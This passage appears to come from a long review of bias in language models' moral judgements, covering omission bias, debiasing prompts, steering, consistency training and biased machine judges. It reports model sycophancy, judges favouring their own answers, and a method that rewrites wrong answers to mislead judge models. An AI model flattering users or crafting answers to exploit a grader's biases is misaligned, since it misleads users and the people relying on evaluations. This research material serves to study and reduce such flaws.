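Reasoning can also reduce a model's bias. In one dilemma, a doctor's colleague is illegally giving free medicine to poor patients. When Llama 3.1 70B had to answer at once, it chose not to report the colleague in one version and not to withdraw a report that was about to go in in the other. After reasoning, it gave most weight to the patients' need for the medicine in both versions, so it declined to report the colleague and chose to withdraw the report.

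To find out what reasoning contributed, Lee and colleagues examined 517 cases in which a model had answered no both times without reasoning. With reasoning, 270 became consistent, 174 stayed the same and 73 changed to two yeses. Models mentioned a moral theory, duty or principle in 61% of the cases that became consistent, 62% of those that changed to two yeses and 45% of those that stayed the same. Appealing to a principle therefore seems to go with a greater tendency to choose action, but not with favouring the same outcome both times.

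A possible reason is that many principles can support intervening under either frame. Each outcome in these dilemmas involves some harm, so the aim of preventing harm can justify intervening whichever outcome is about to happen. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation and leave the cause of the shift to future work. The totals imply that reasoning also turned several dozen previously consistent pairs into pairs of yes answers, so the rise in action bias did not come only from overcorrecting omission bias.

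### Why two prompts backfired

Arguing for the opposite answer raised the omission bias rate in six of the eight models, and imagining the reversed frame raised it in all eight. Schwitzgebel and Cushman had given people similar advice, to consider both sides and other ways of describing the case, but it had no detectable effect on their biases.

Lee and colleagues point out that both prompts ask for a tentative answer before any reasoning. When a case is hard, that answer may well be "no", and the reasoning may then just defend it. The two prompts that did help ask for an answer only after the model has considered what matters in the case.

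This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because no prompt asked for the reversed frame without a first answer. The answer formats also differed. The two prompts that mentioned a principle or the reversed frame required a final line of the form "Answer 1: yes|no", while the other two required "ANSWER: yes" or "ANSWER: no".

That difference may have affected the results. Llama 3.1 8B answered no twice on 90% of pairs with the principle prompt and 96% with the reversed-frame prompt, compared with 38% and 43% with the other two prompts. The principle prompt does not ask for a tentative answer, so early commitment cannot explain the 90%, but the format might. Excluding this model, 76% of pairs were consistent when models stated a principle and 74% when they thought step by step.

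### Telling a model to be fair

A simpler approach is to tell the model not to be biased. *Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) traces this idea, called moral self-correction, to work by Ganguli and colleagues in 2023. The model gets an abstract instruction, such as "please do not be biased", and has to improve its answer without being told what was wrong with it.

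*Intrinsic Self-correction for Enhanced Morality* (2024) argues that this improvement is superficial, because the instruction changes a model's answers more than its hidden states (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees, but finds that self-correction is still effective and that performance stabilizes.

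A superficial correction might fail when the wording changes. This is a more practical worry than bias in the hidden states, which may not matter to someone who gets a fair answer. *DeFrame* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested the effect of wording with social stereotypes. For example, a question can express the same stereotype by saying that men are more rational than women or that women are more emotional than men.

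Researchers measured a model's bias with positive and negative wordings and called the difference framing disparity. A score of 0 means no bias, and a positive score means the model follows the stereotype. On questions about disability, Llama 3.2 3B scored −13 with positive wording and +28 with negative wording. The disparity is 41 points, but the average of the two scores is only about 7. Earlier debiasing prompts, including one based on the 2023 instruction, generally reduced average bias but often left much of the disparity.

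DeFrame also introduces a method of the same name, which has four steps. The model answers the question, rewords the question with the opposite framing, writes a short guideline for answering both versions fairly, and revises its first answer. On BBQ, a benchmark about social stereotypes, this reduced framing disparity by 92% and bias by 93% on average across eight models. The method takes four model calls per question instead of one.

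DeFrame closely resembles the OMIT prompt that did the most harm, since both get a first answer and then turn to the opposite frame. DeFrame also makes the model write out the other question and a rule that covers both, but the different results may have more to do with the task. Lim and colleagues used only BBQ questions that don't give enough information for an answer, so "unknown" is always correct. A model can become both fair and consistent on these questions just by choosing "unknown" more often, but that option isn't available to someone deciding whether to stop their friend from killing the deer.

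The gains also varied more than the averages suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, DeFrame nearly eliminated the disparity for disability but reduced the gender disparity only from 3.9 to 2.5 points. Asking this model to revise its answer, without DeFrame's other steps, removed most of its average gender bias but widened the gender disparity to 5.1 points. On a different set of prompts about stereotypes, the gap in harmful replies between positive and negative wordings fell from 3.1 to 1.7 percentage points.

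The effect of a debiasing instruction also depends on the bias. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on four families of bias, using tasks with a standard for scoring answers. The table shows how the instruction changed the scores, which measure accuracy except where noted.

| Family | Example of the bias | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Picking the first option in a survey question | +40.5% (independence from position) |
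| Social | Filling a gap in a story with a stereotype | +5.9% |
| Information processing | Preferring whichever product comes first | −1.1% |
| Judgement | Letting an irrelevant number shift an estimate | −4.4% |

The improvement in response biases is hard to interpret because the measure gives a perfect score to a model that picks the first option half the time, whereas random choice would pick it only 36.8% of the time. A model could therefore score very well and still favour the first option. The bias in this benchmark most similar to omission bias is status quo bias, a preference for keeping things as they are. It belongs to the judgement family, where the instruction made bias worse.

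### Altering a model's hidden states

Huang and colleagues also tried to remove biases from Llama and Qwen directly, with a technique called activation steering. They gave each model many pairs of prompts, one encouraging a bias and the other discouraging it, and recorded the hidden states. The average difference between the two gave them a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they subtracted a multiple of v from its hidden state, h:

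h′ = h − αv

The number α sets the strength of the change. At the best settings, the bias score fell by 26% to 32%. Llama's average score across 25 benchmarks of other abilities fell by less than one percentage point. Qwen's fell by 19.0 points when the researchers steered against judgement biases and by 10.8 points when they steered against information-processing biases.

In a control experiment, random directions also reduced the bias, and the directions learned from the prompts did only 1.6% better. This counts against the idea that v represents the bias and that subtracting v removes it. Much of the effect may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. A direction learned from one family of biases worked almost as well on the others, but this is not very informative for the same reason.

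### Retraining a model to argue better

Retraining changes the model itself, so unlike prompts and steering, it doesn't have to be applied to every question. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, retrained Google's Gemma 4 4B to argue better about moral dilemmas, hoping that better arguments would lead to better verdicts. They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works of literature and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties in each dilemma as described.

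For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the point of view of an assigned ethical theory. It then judged every pair of its own arguments in both orders, and training made it more likely to write arguments like the winners. The researchers tested the trained model on other material and compared it with the original model given four carefully chosen worked examples in its prompt, which takes much less compute.

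| Test | Original model | After retraining | Original with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sides with the narrator whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Retraining more than halved the order effect, but it barely changed sycophancy and made the other two results slightly worse. It mainly changed the model's style. The retrained model used words such as "must" and "should" more often, and indirect, hedged advice fell from 25.5% to 6.2% of replies. A more decisive model is less likely to change its answer when the order of the options changes, whether or not the answer is good.

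The worked examples reduced both the order effect and sycophancy more than retraining did, but the model then accepted the user's framing far more often. Randomly chosen examples also cut order-driven changes, to 4.3%, but did not reduce sycophancy. Since such different methods all reduce the order effect, a smaller order effect is weak evidence that a model's moral judgement has improved.

### Retraining a model to ignore irrelevant cues

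Consistency training targets the problem more directly by teaching a model to respond the same way with and without an irrelevant cue, such as "I believe the answer is B". Irpan, Turner and Kurzeja (2025) report in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that two versions of this training made Gemini 2.5 Flash less susceptible to such cues, including those that produce sycophancy. The method is attractive for moral questions because the training target is the model's own response to the prompt without the cue, so nobody has to supply correct answers.

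However, a model cannot learn when to follow a cue if it is trained without correct answers. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of consistency training in two small models, using multiple-choice questions with known answers. All four made the models less likely to follow wrong hints. But right hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, and usually 1.1 to 1.4 times as much on the main measure.

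The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, the hint always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong hints.

Narrators in moral cases sometimes add relevant information about themselves, as when they admit to a pattern of behaviour. A model that learned to discount everything narrators say about themselves would be more consistent, but its judgements would sometimes be worse.

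Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, tried to solve this by retraining Qwen3 4B on questions with uninformative cues. The questions came with claims such as "90% of people choose B", which were right half the time. They rewarded correct answers and penalised following a false claim, but gave no bonus for agreeing with a true one. The model's accuracy when the claim was false rose from 70.1% to 83.3%.

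Much of that gain may come from the model answering better in general. On a validation set of 246 questions, retraining raised accuracy without any claim from 66.2% to 80.8%, but accuracy with a false claim only from 63.3% to 68.7%. The false claim lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 12 points and the original's by only 3. The retrained model was still more accurate, and it changed its answers slightly less often when the claim was added, but the claim still affected its answers. A debiasing prompt lowered accuracy without any claim to 40.9%, far below either model.

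This method is difficult to use on moral dilemmas, because researchers can't make a claim right half the time unless they know the right answer. They could instead reward answers that follow a chosen moral theory, but that standard would only be valid for people who accept the theory. An and Du (2025) did something similar in *MoralReason*. They trained models to apply utilitarianism, deontology or virtue ethics to new cases, using the same 680 dilemmas from which Lee and colleagues built OMIT.

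### Do the gains carry over to other biases?

Nobody can list every irrelevant feature that might affect a moral verdict, so a remedy is much more useful if it also reduces biases it did not target. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports that training a model against one bias reduced biased reasoning across eight others. But Gupta and colleagues found weaker effects on the five types of cue they left out of training, and one of the four methods had almost no effect on these in Llama.

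Retraining a model to resist one bias seems to help most with similar biases. Wang and colleagues trained their model only on claims about what most people choose, but on the validation set its accuracy also rose from 60.5% to 74.0% when the prompt falsely claimed expert support. Its bias towards the first option shrank but remained large. The original model was 51 percentage points more accurate when the correct answer came first than when it came second, and retraining reduced this gap to 25 points.

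Consistency training is difficult to apply to order bias, as its developers acknowledged in 2024, because it needs a version of the prompt without the bias, and options have to appear in some order. Reducing a bias in one task also may not reduce it in another. Gemma's verdicts on dilemmas became less sensitive to order after retraining, but when De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had it compare two arguments, swapping them changed its preference in 38.5% of cases, up from about 30%.

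Trying to reduce one bias can make others worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 experiments on ten models, using four techniques to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession. The score for the targeted category improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while 31.5% of the scores for other categories got significantly worse. The score combines fairness with coherence, so some of these models may have become less coherent rather than more prejudiced. The models were fairly small, with at most seven billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

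*A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (2026) found the opposite in even smaller models, where reducing gender and race stereotypes also improved scores for religion, nationality and other categories. TinyBERT's overall score went from 58.2 to 46.2, where 50 is neutral, so the model ended up leaning slightly against stereotypes. Whether side effects help or harm seems to depend on the technique and the model, so researchers have to measure them each time.

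The effect of retraining also depends on how the model behaved beforehand. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, acknowledges that this training can increase sycophancy in models built to study sycophancy. According to Gupta and colleagues, those models were already sycophantic before the training.

The most promising way to avoid swapping one bias for its opposite is to train against both at once. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a method with two rewards, one for treating opposing political requests in the same tone and one for being equally helpful with them. A model trained with only the first reward became evasive, while one trained with only the second argued uncritically for whatever position the user wanted. Using both rewards prevented both problems. Lee and colleagues name training as a natural next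 step for omission bias. There too, a reward that penalised only double noes could teach a model to say yes twice, so it would have to penalise double yeses as well.

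## Can other judges correct a biased machine judge?

To reward a model for good moral reasoning, developers have to grade its reasoning. People are too slow and expensive to grade millions of answers, so another language model often acts as a machine judge. These judges have their own biases, and may favour the answer they read first, the longer answer, or an answer labelled as their own. Developers can remove much of this bias by changing what the judge sees or by adding judges with different biases, but neither method removes a bias that all the judges share.

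### How a machine judge grades moral reasoning

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, describe two common ways to use a machine judge. In pairwise choice, the judge picks the better of two answers to the same question. In scoring, it gives a single answer a number. They warn that objective scoring is difficult without a reference answer, because context easily sways the score. Pairwise choice reduces this problem, but it shows only which answer is better, and both may be bad.

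Both methods leave the judge to decide what good moral reasoning is. A third method gives it a rubric, a list of specific things that a good answer should contain or avoid. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses rubrics to test moral reasoning, with 23,018 criteria across 1,000 scenarios. In some scenarios a person wants advice, for instance on whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend cooked to show they care. In others an AI agent has to decide on its own what to do, for instance whether to bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

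The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, who wrote a rubric of at least 20 criteria for each scenario. A second expert reviewed each rubric. One criterion might be that the answer lists the people affected. Each criterion has a weight from +3, for something critically important, to −3, for something critically harmful. The machine judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion. An answer scores 100 if it meets every positive criterion and no negative one, and 0 if it does the reverse. On a rubric with only three criteria, weighted +3, +2 and −3, an answer that met just the first would score 75, because it would get 6 of 8 possible points: 3 for meeting the first criterion and 3 for not meeting the negative one.

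This replaces one hard question with about 23 easier ones. Seeing whether an answer mentions the friend's feelings takes much less moral judgement than deciding whether the advice is good. A rubric can also give credit to good reasoning on either side of a dilemma. To check this, Chiu and colleagues had experts write high-quality arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, which is no sign of favouritism, though 30 cases are too few to rule out a small bias.

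The judge still makes mistakes on the easier questions. Two experts checked three models' answers to 100 of the scenarios, producing 7,176 labels to compare with the machine judges' decisions. The researchers measured agreement with an F1 score, on which 100 is perfect, and took each judge's worst result across the three models and two kinds of scenario. GPT-5 scored highest, at 77.5, but cost $156. They used gpt-oss-120b instead because it scored 76.3 for $1.91.

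Even a perfect judge would give misleading grades with a poor rubric. The experts had instructions to write criteria that most good answers would meet, without tying them to one line of argument. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 of the criteria against this rule and rewrite those that broke it, then had Gemini 3.1 Pro review the changes. The process changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

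Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original scores made models' moral reasoning look worse than it is. Some of the original criteria seem too demanding, for example because they combine two requirements in one criterion. But making a criterion easier raises scores whether or not the original was fair, and here a language model decided which of the philosophers' criteria were flawed. It is safer to conclude that the absolute scores mean little, because rewording the rubric moved the average by 18.4 points, more than the 11.7 points between the best model and the worst. The ranking changed less, with Gemini 2.5 Pro first and Claude Sonnet 4 last both times.

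### Position and length

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. It was strong when the retrained Gemma model compared pairs of moral arguments. The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Beyond the Surface* and averaged the probabilities. If a judge gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, the average is 55%, and that answer wins narrowly.

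If position affects the judge as Huang's logistic formula describes, averaging over the two orders picks the answer the judge would favour without position bias, however strong that bias is. But the margin may be tiny. A judge that always picked the first answer would give both answers exactly 50%, which is fair but doesn't show which is better. Anyone who averages over the two orders should therefore also report how often the order decided the winner.

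Length bias is harder to deal with because a longer answer may be better. Ye and colleagues isolate the bias by having a model lengthen an answer without adding information, then checking whether the judge changes its choice. Length also matters with a rubric because an answer that covers more points has more chances to meet a criterion.

This seems to have affected the MoReBench rankings. Chiu and colleagues mainly graded the reasoning that models write before they answer. In three families of models, including Claude 4, the smallest model scored highest, perhaps because small models write out steps that larger ones skip. The researchers then calculated a second score that corrects for length:

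corrected score = average score × 1,000 / average length in characters

After this correction, the largest model in each of those three families came first. But the correction is severe. It divides each score by the answer's length in thousands of characters, so 80% in 2,000 characters becomes 40%, while 40% in 500 characters becomes 80%. This assumes that the second thousand characters of moral reasoning should be worth as much as the first, even though the most obvious considerations usually come early. It is simpler to set the same length limit for every answer beforehand, as Chen and colleagues did when comparing models, although the limit may exclude something worth saying.

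### Does a judge favour its own answers?

A machine judge shows self-preference when it rates its own output above equally good output from others. It is hard to establish that the outputs are equally good. A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better.

Chen and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing each judge with a panel of three other models. When Qwen2.5 72B compared its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it chose its own 52.3% of the time. The panel chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated them. A comparison with Llama alone, which chose Qwen's answers only 50.0% of the time, could have suggested that Qwen favoured itself.

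Self-preference, measured as how often the judge chose its own answers minus how often the panel chose them, was much lower in larger models. It was 41.7 percentage points for the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. However, this difference may have little to do with favouritism. The small model was comparing its answers with those of the far larger Llama 3.1 70B. A judge that guessed would choose its own answers half the time, so if the panel chose them less than 10% of the time, guessing alone would produce a score of more than 40 points.

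Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, excluded any model that picked the better of two answers of clearly different quality less than 80% of the time. They then measured self-preference only on pairs of answers whose average ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were within a quarter of a point of each other out of ten. In one such pair, both answers recommend cleaning a showerhead by soaking it in a bag of vinegar.

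Across 20 models, the more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and several of the most capable favoured their own answers markedly. Asking judges to compare answers on one aspect at a time, instead of overall, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. These measurements rely on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equal in quality. When three human experts grouped answers by quality, in cases chosen to be difficult, their groupings matched the two models' for 79.8% of pairs. Some apparent self-preference could therefore be reasonable disagreement with GPT-5 and Gemini about quality.

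Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided the problem of writing style by having models select story elements instead of writing stories. They gave ten models a pool of 200 one-sentence elements, such as events and characters, and asked each model 30 times to choose the 20 that would make the best story. All ten then rated the resulting 300 selections on a seven-point scale, without being told which model had made each one.

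At first, some judges seemed to favour themselves. Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections 1.09 points higher than the others, and GPT-5.5 rated its own 0.86 points higher. But nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. The average fell to 0.003 points without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

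This does not rule out self-preference. A judge may favour its own style of writing, whether or not it recognises the style as its own, and a list of story elements has no such style. Chen and colleagues found some evidence for this. When another model rewrote both answers in the same style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points in Llama 3.1 8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 in the 70B version. Removing the author's name from an essay on a moral dilemma may therefore not be enough to hide who wrote it.

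The most reliable remedy is to use a judge that wrote none of the answers and so has none of its own to favour, preferably one from another developer. It might still favour answers from a closely related model, and Yang and colleagues cite evidence that judges can favour particular families of models. A judge from another developer may also share biases unrelated to authorship.

### What the judge knows about the author

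The judges in the story experiment showed no overall self-preference when authorship was hidden, but they favoured work labelled as their own. In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one made by the judge and one by another model. They showed the judge each selection twice, labelled once as its own and once as the work of "another language model". The average score was about 4.9 with the first label and 4.5 with the second, whichever model had made the selection. All ten judges showed this preference.

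This is easy to fix, because nobody has to tell the judge who wrote an answer. Labels that name a group of people can have a similar effect. In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models* (*Science Advances*, 2025), Germani and Spitale asked four models to evaluate 4,800 statements on 24 social, political and public health topics. According to the University of Zurich's *New Publication*, the models included Grok, Mistral, DeepSeek and OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers sometimes named no author and sometimes attributed the statement to another language model or to a person of a stated nationality. They collected 192,000 assessments, ten per statement from each model.

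When the author of a statement was hidden, the models largely agreed with one another and with their own earlier assessments. Every model agreed less with the statements when the researchers attributed them to Chinese people. According to the study's preprint, DeepSeek Reasoner was particularly affected, even though a Chinese company developed it. Choosing a judge from a different developer or country would not have avoided this bias.

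Who makes a claim can sometimes be evidence of whether it is true. A judge that cannot check a figure about hospital beds might reasonably trust a hospital administrator over a stranger. Nationality is a much poorer guide, and it has no bearing on whether a moral argument is sound. In the University of Zurich's press release, Spitale concludes that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges." The experiment better supports the narrower recommendation of hiding the author's identity from the judge.

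An editor can remove identifying details when the judge grades an essay or a piece of advice. This is harder when the judge has to decide who was in the wrong, because the people in the story are part of the case. An editor can remove their nationalities but not, for example, the fact that one employs the other, because that may matter morally.

### Biases that nobody has listed

Swapping the order, limiting length and hiding the author each address one known bias, but there are many others. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines 12 biases, including a preference for answers with citations, attractive formatting or a confident tone, even when the content is wrong. It distinguishes these from ordinary errors, such as missing an arithmetic mistake. A judge that lacks the knowledge to spot a wrong answer needs to be more capable, and changing how the answer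 is presented will not help.

No list of biases is likely to be complete. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search for new ones. Starting from seven known biases, the model rewrote wrong answers to make the judge more likely to choose them, and examined the judge's explanations for its mistakes. It then proposed new biases and tested them on questions with known answers. The search found between 14 and 48 biases in each of seven small open models. One was a tendency to overvalue information because it was new or unusual.

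Edits that exploited these biases raised the judges' error rates by 6.9 percentage points on average. That figure is probably too high, because the researchers kept every bias that raised the error rate at all, then measured the average effect on the same questions. The average therefore includes chance increases but leaves out chance decreases. But the increase for Llama 3.1 8B was 10.8 points, and chance is unlikely to explain all of that.

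### What a panel can remove

A panel of judges can reduce biases that nobody has identified. If one judge is too harsh and another too lenient, their average may be about right. A simple model shows how much averaging can help.

Suppose that each judge scores an answer from 0 to 1 and that there is a correct score. The error of judge i is the difference between the two, which has two parts:

eᵢ = β + uᵢ

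The first part, β (beta), is a bias that all the judges share. The second, uᵢ, varies from case to case and averages zero. Its standard deviation, σ (sigma), measures how widely it varies. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely the judges' values of uᵢ move together. At 0, knowing that one judge was too harsh on a case doesn't help predict whether another was, while at 1 the judges always err together.

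The panel's score is the average of n judges' scores, so its error is β plus the average of the uᵢ. Averaging does nothing to β, because the average of identical numbers is the same number. The scatter does shrink. The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by n². There are n variances, each equal to σ², and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². This gives:

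variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The expected squared error is the square of the bias plus this variance:

expected squared error = β² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Suppose β = 0.2, σ = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5. The shared bias adds 0.04 to the squared error, whatever the size of the panel. The last column gives the square root of the total squared error, which is the typical size of the error on the original scale.

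| Number of judges | Shared bias | Remaining scatter | Total squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.0495 | 0.0895 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0.045 | 0.085 | 0.29 |

Ten judges reduce the typical error only from 0.36 to 0.30, and an unlimited panel could reduce it only to 0.29. Three judges achieve two-thirds of the reduction in squared error that an unlimited panel would, and ten achieve 90%. Removing the shared bias would reduce the error far more. A single judge with the same scatter but no shared bias would have a squared error of 0.09, almost as low as the unlimited panel's.

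A bias that only one judge has counts as part of the scatter here, so a panel can reduce it. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a study in which seven models judged more than 10,000 dilemmas from the forum "Am I the Asshole". Llama 2 blamed the narrator in 79.2% of cases, while Claude Haiku cleared the narrator in 86.9%. No single model came close to the consensus of the forum's users, but the models' combined verdicts did, perhaps because their different biases largely cancelled out.

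A panel can rank models accurately and still be a poor guide to individual cases. Chen and colleagues compared their panel's verdicts with people's on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The panel preferred the larger model's answer 66% of the time and people preferred it 63% of the time, but the panel and the people chose the same answer in only 74 cases. The totals were close because many of the disagreements cancelled out. Some disagreement is to be expected, because people also disagree with each other. In a study that Yang and colleagues cite, people agreed on 81% to 82% of similar comparisons.

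### How often models err together

The value of a panel depends heavily on ρ. If the judges' errors were independent, ten of them would reduce the scatter in the table from 0.09 to 0.009 instead of 0.0495. But language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would match a third of the time.

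Models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, made more similar errors, which is a good reason to build a panel from different sources. But larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers, so the most desirable models for a panel may be the least useful for correcting one another. These results came from questions with right answers. Nobody can calculate how closely models' errors correlate on moral dilemmas without first agreeing on the answers.

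Running one model many times makes an even weaker panel. In Huang's tests, rewording a question changed a model's moral ratings far more than repeating it did, so ten runs with the same prompt add little to a single run. A majority vote does not solve the problem either, because judges who share a bias can outvote those who don't, and majority verdicts on related questions can contradict each other even if every judge is consistent.

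### A bias that people and models share

Adding people to the panel does not correct a bias that they share with the models, even though people and models make their judgements in very different ways. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied one possible example in *Road Rage Against the Machine*: people blame driverless cars more than human drivers for the same accident.

The researchers wrote a new story so that the models could not have seen people's answers to it in their training data. In the story, another vehicle suddenly changes lanes, and a supermarket's delivery vehicle swerves to avoid it, goes out of control and kills a pedestrian. In one version a person is driving the delivery vehicle, and in the other it drives itself. The researchers asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and 259 people in China to rate, from 1 to 10, how much blame the driver or the automated system deserved.

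| Judge | Human driver | Driverless vehicle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5.24 | 6.73 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4 | 3.80 | 6.72 | 2.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.35 | 6.38 | 1.03 |

People and both models blamed the driverless vehicle more. A panel that weighted the three equally would show a difference in blame of 1.81 points, larger than the difference in people's ratings alone. The judges' ratings would look like independent support for one another, even though all three might be making the same mistake.

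Chu and colleagues leave open whether the difference is justified, for instance because advanced technology should meet a higher standard than a person with human reflexes. Another possible justification is that the driverless version of the question covered the automated system and its manufacturer together. It could be reasonable to blame a company that had years to prepare for such an emergency more than a driver who had a second to react.

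The other results were less consistent. In an earlier crash story, GPT-4 and people again blamed the automated system more, but GPT-3.5 showed no clear difference. In four accidents caused by bad luck, such as a falling tree, GPT-4 rated the driverless car's actions as more harmful overall but held the car less responsible in two of the four. The models' responses all date from 2023, so the study shows that people and models can share such a pattern but doesn't establish that today's models share it.

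People and models may also share the bias for different reasons. GPT-4's explanations did not mention the factors that psychologists have proposed to explain it in people, such as seeing the machine's act as more intentional. The cause would matter to someone trying to retrain the model, but it does not affect the average. If two judges are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, their average is wrong by that amount too.

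### Correcting the judge with human labels

If people do not share a judge's bias, a small sample of their verdicts can correct it. Suppose that a machine judge marks 10,000 pieces of moral advice as acceptable or not, and that people mark a random 200 of them. The people's marks are the human labels. One could ignore the judge and use only the 200 labels, but that would waste the other 9,800 answers. Statisticians have developed a way to use both, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

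corrected average = J̄ + (1/n) Σ (Hᵢ − Jᵢ)

J̄ is the judge's average mark over all the answers, and Hᵢ and Jᵢ are the human's and the judge's marks for answer i in the labelled sample of n answers. The second term is the average human mark minus the average judge mark in that sample. If the judge accepts 80% of all the answers, but in the sample it accepts 78% and people accept 70%, the correction is −8 percentage points and the corrected figure is 72%.

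If the labelled answers are a random sample, the estimate has no systematic error relative to the human labels, however biased the judge is. A bad judge only makes the estimate less precise. When the judge has marked very many answers, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the second term, so the variance of the estimate is about Var(H − J)/n, compared with Var(H)/n from the labels alone. The judge helps if its differences from people vary less than people's marks do.

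In the example, suppose that the judge wrongly accepts 10% of the advice and wrongly rejects 2%. Then Var(H − J) is 0.114, while Var(H) is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The 200 labels are now as informative as about 370 would be without the judge. Giving the judge's marks slightly less weight improves this to about 400. With the best possible weight, the variance is:

Var(H)(1 − r²)/n

where r is the correlation between the judge's marks and people's. The judge multiplies the value of each label by 1/(1 − r²), which is about 2 here.

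Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller. This limit matters most for the newest models, which developers often have to evaluate with judges that are no more accurate than the models themselves.

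An example with right and wrong answers shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that a model answers 90% of questions correctly and that the judge grades 90% of those answers correctly. The model and the judge then make mistakes equally often, so when the judge marks an answer wrong, the answer is often right. The judge is most useful if all its errors are rejections of good answers. Then r² is 0.44, and 556 human labels combined with the judge's labels can match the precision of 1,000 human labels alone. If half its errors are wrong rejections and half are wrong acceptances, r² is only 0.20, and the same precision takes about 800 human labels.

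A judge that is much better than the model it evaluates can save more human labelling. For moral reasoning, though, "better" can only mean closer to the human labels, unless there is an independent way to tell which verdicts are right. The 7,176 labels that Chiu and colleagues used to choose their judge could also help correct its scores. They come from only 100 scenarios, however, and a judge that misreads a scenario is likely to get several of that scenario's criteria wrong, so the labels provide less information than 7,176 independent ones would.

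The method corrects the average verdict but not individual verdicts, so opposite errors in different groups can cancel out and go uncorrected. If a judge were two points too harsh on driverless cars and two points too lenient on human drivers, and the sample contained equal numbers of each, the overall correction would be zero. Calculating a separate correction for each group solves this, but it requires enough human labels in every group. In the supermarket crash, separate corrections would reduce GPT-4's difference in blame from 2.92 points to the 1.49 points found in people. If people are also biased against driverless cars, their bias would remain.

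## How could a machine correct the biases of human judges?

Checking a machine judge against people leaves the people's biases in place. Some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed a machine that would help people correct their own moral judgements. It could apply their principles more carefully than they do, question them about inconsistencies, or learn from their choices and filter out influences they reject. Several of these proposals start from ideal observer theory to define what counts as a correction.

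### The ideal observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth set out the best-known modern version of this theory in 1952. On his account, a moral statement is about how an ideal observer would react, for instance with approval or disapproval. The observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture and use them all at once. The observer has no personal stake in the case, feels no emotions that could distort the verdict, judges consistently, and is otherwise like an ordinary person. The observer has to know all the non-moral facts because choosing only the relevant ones would already require a moral judgement.

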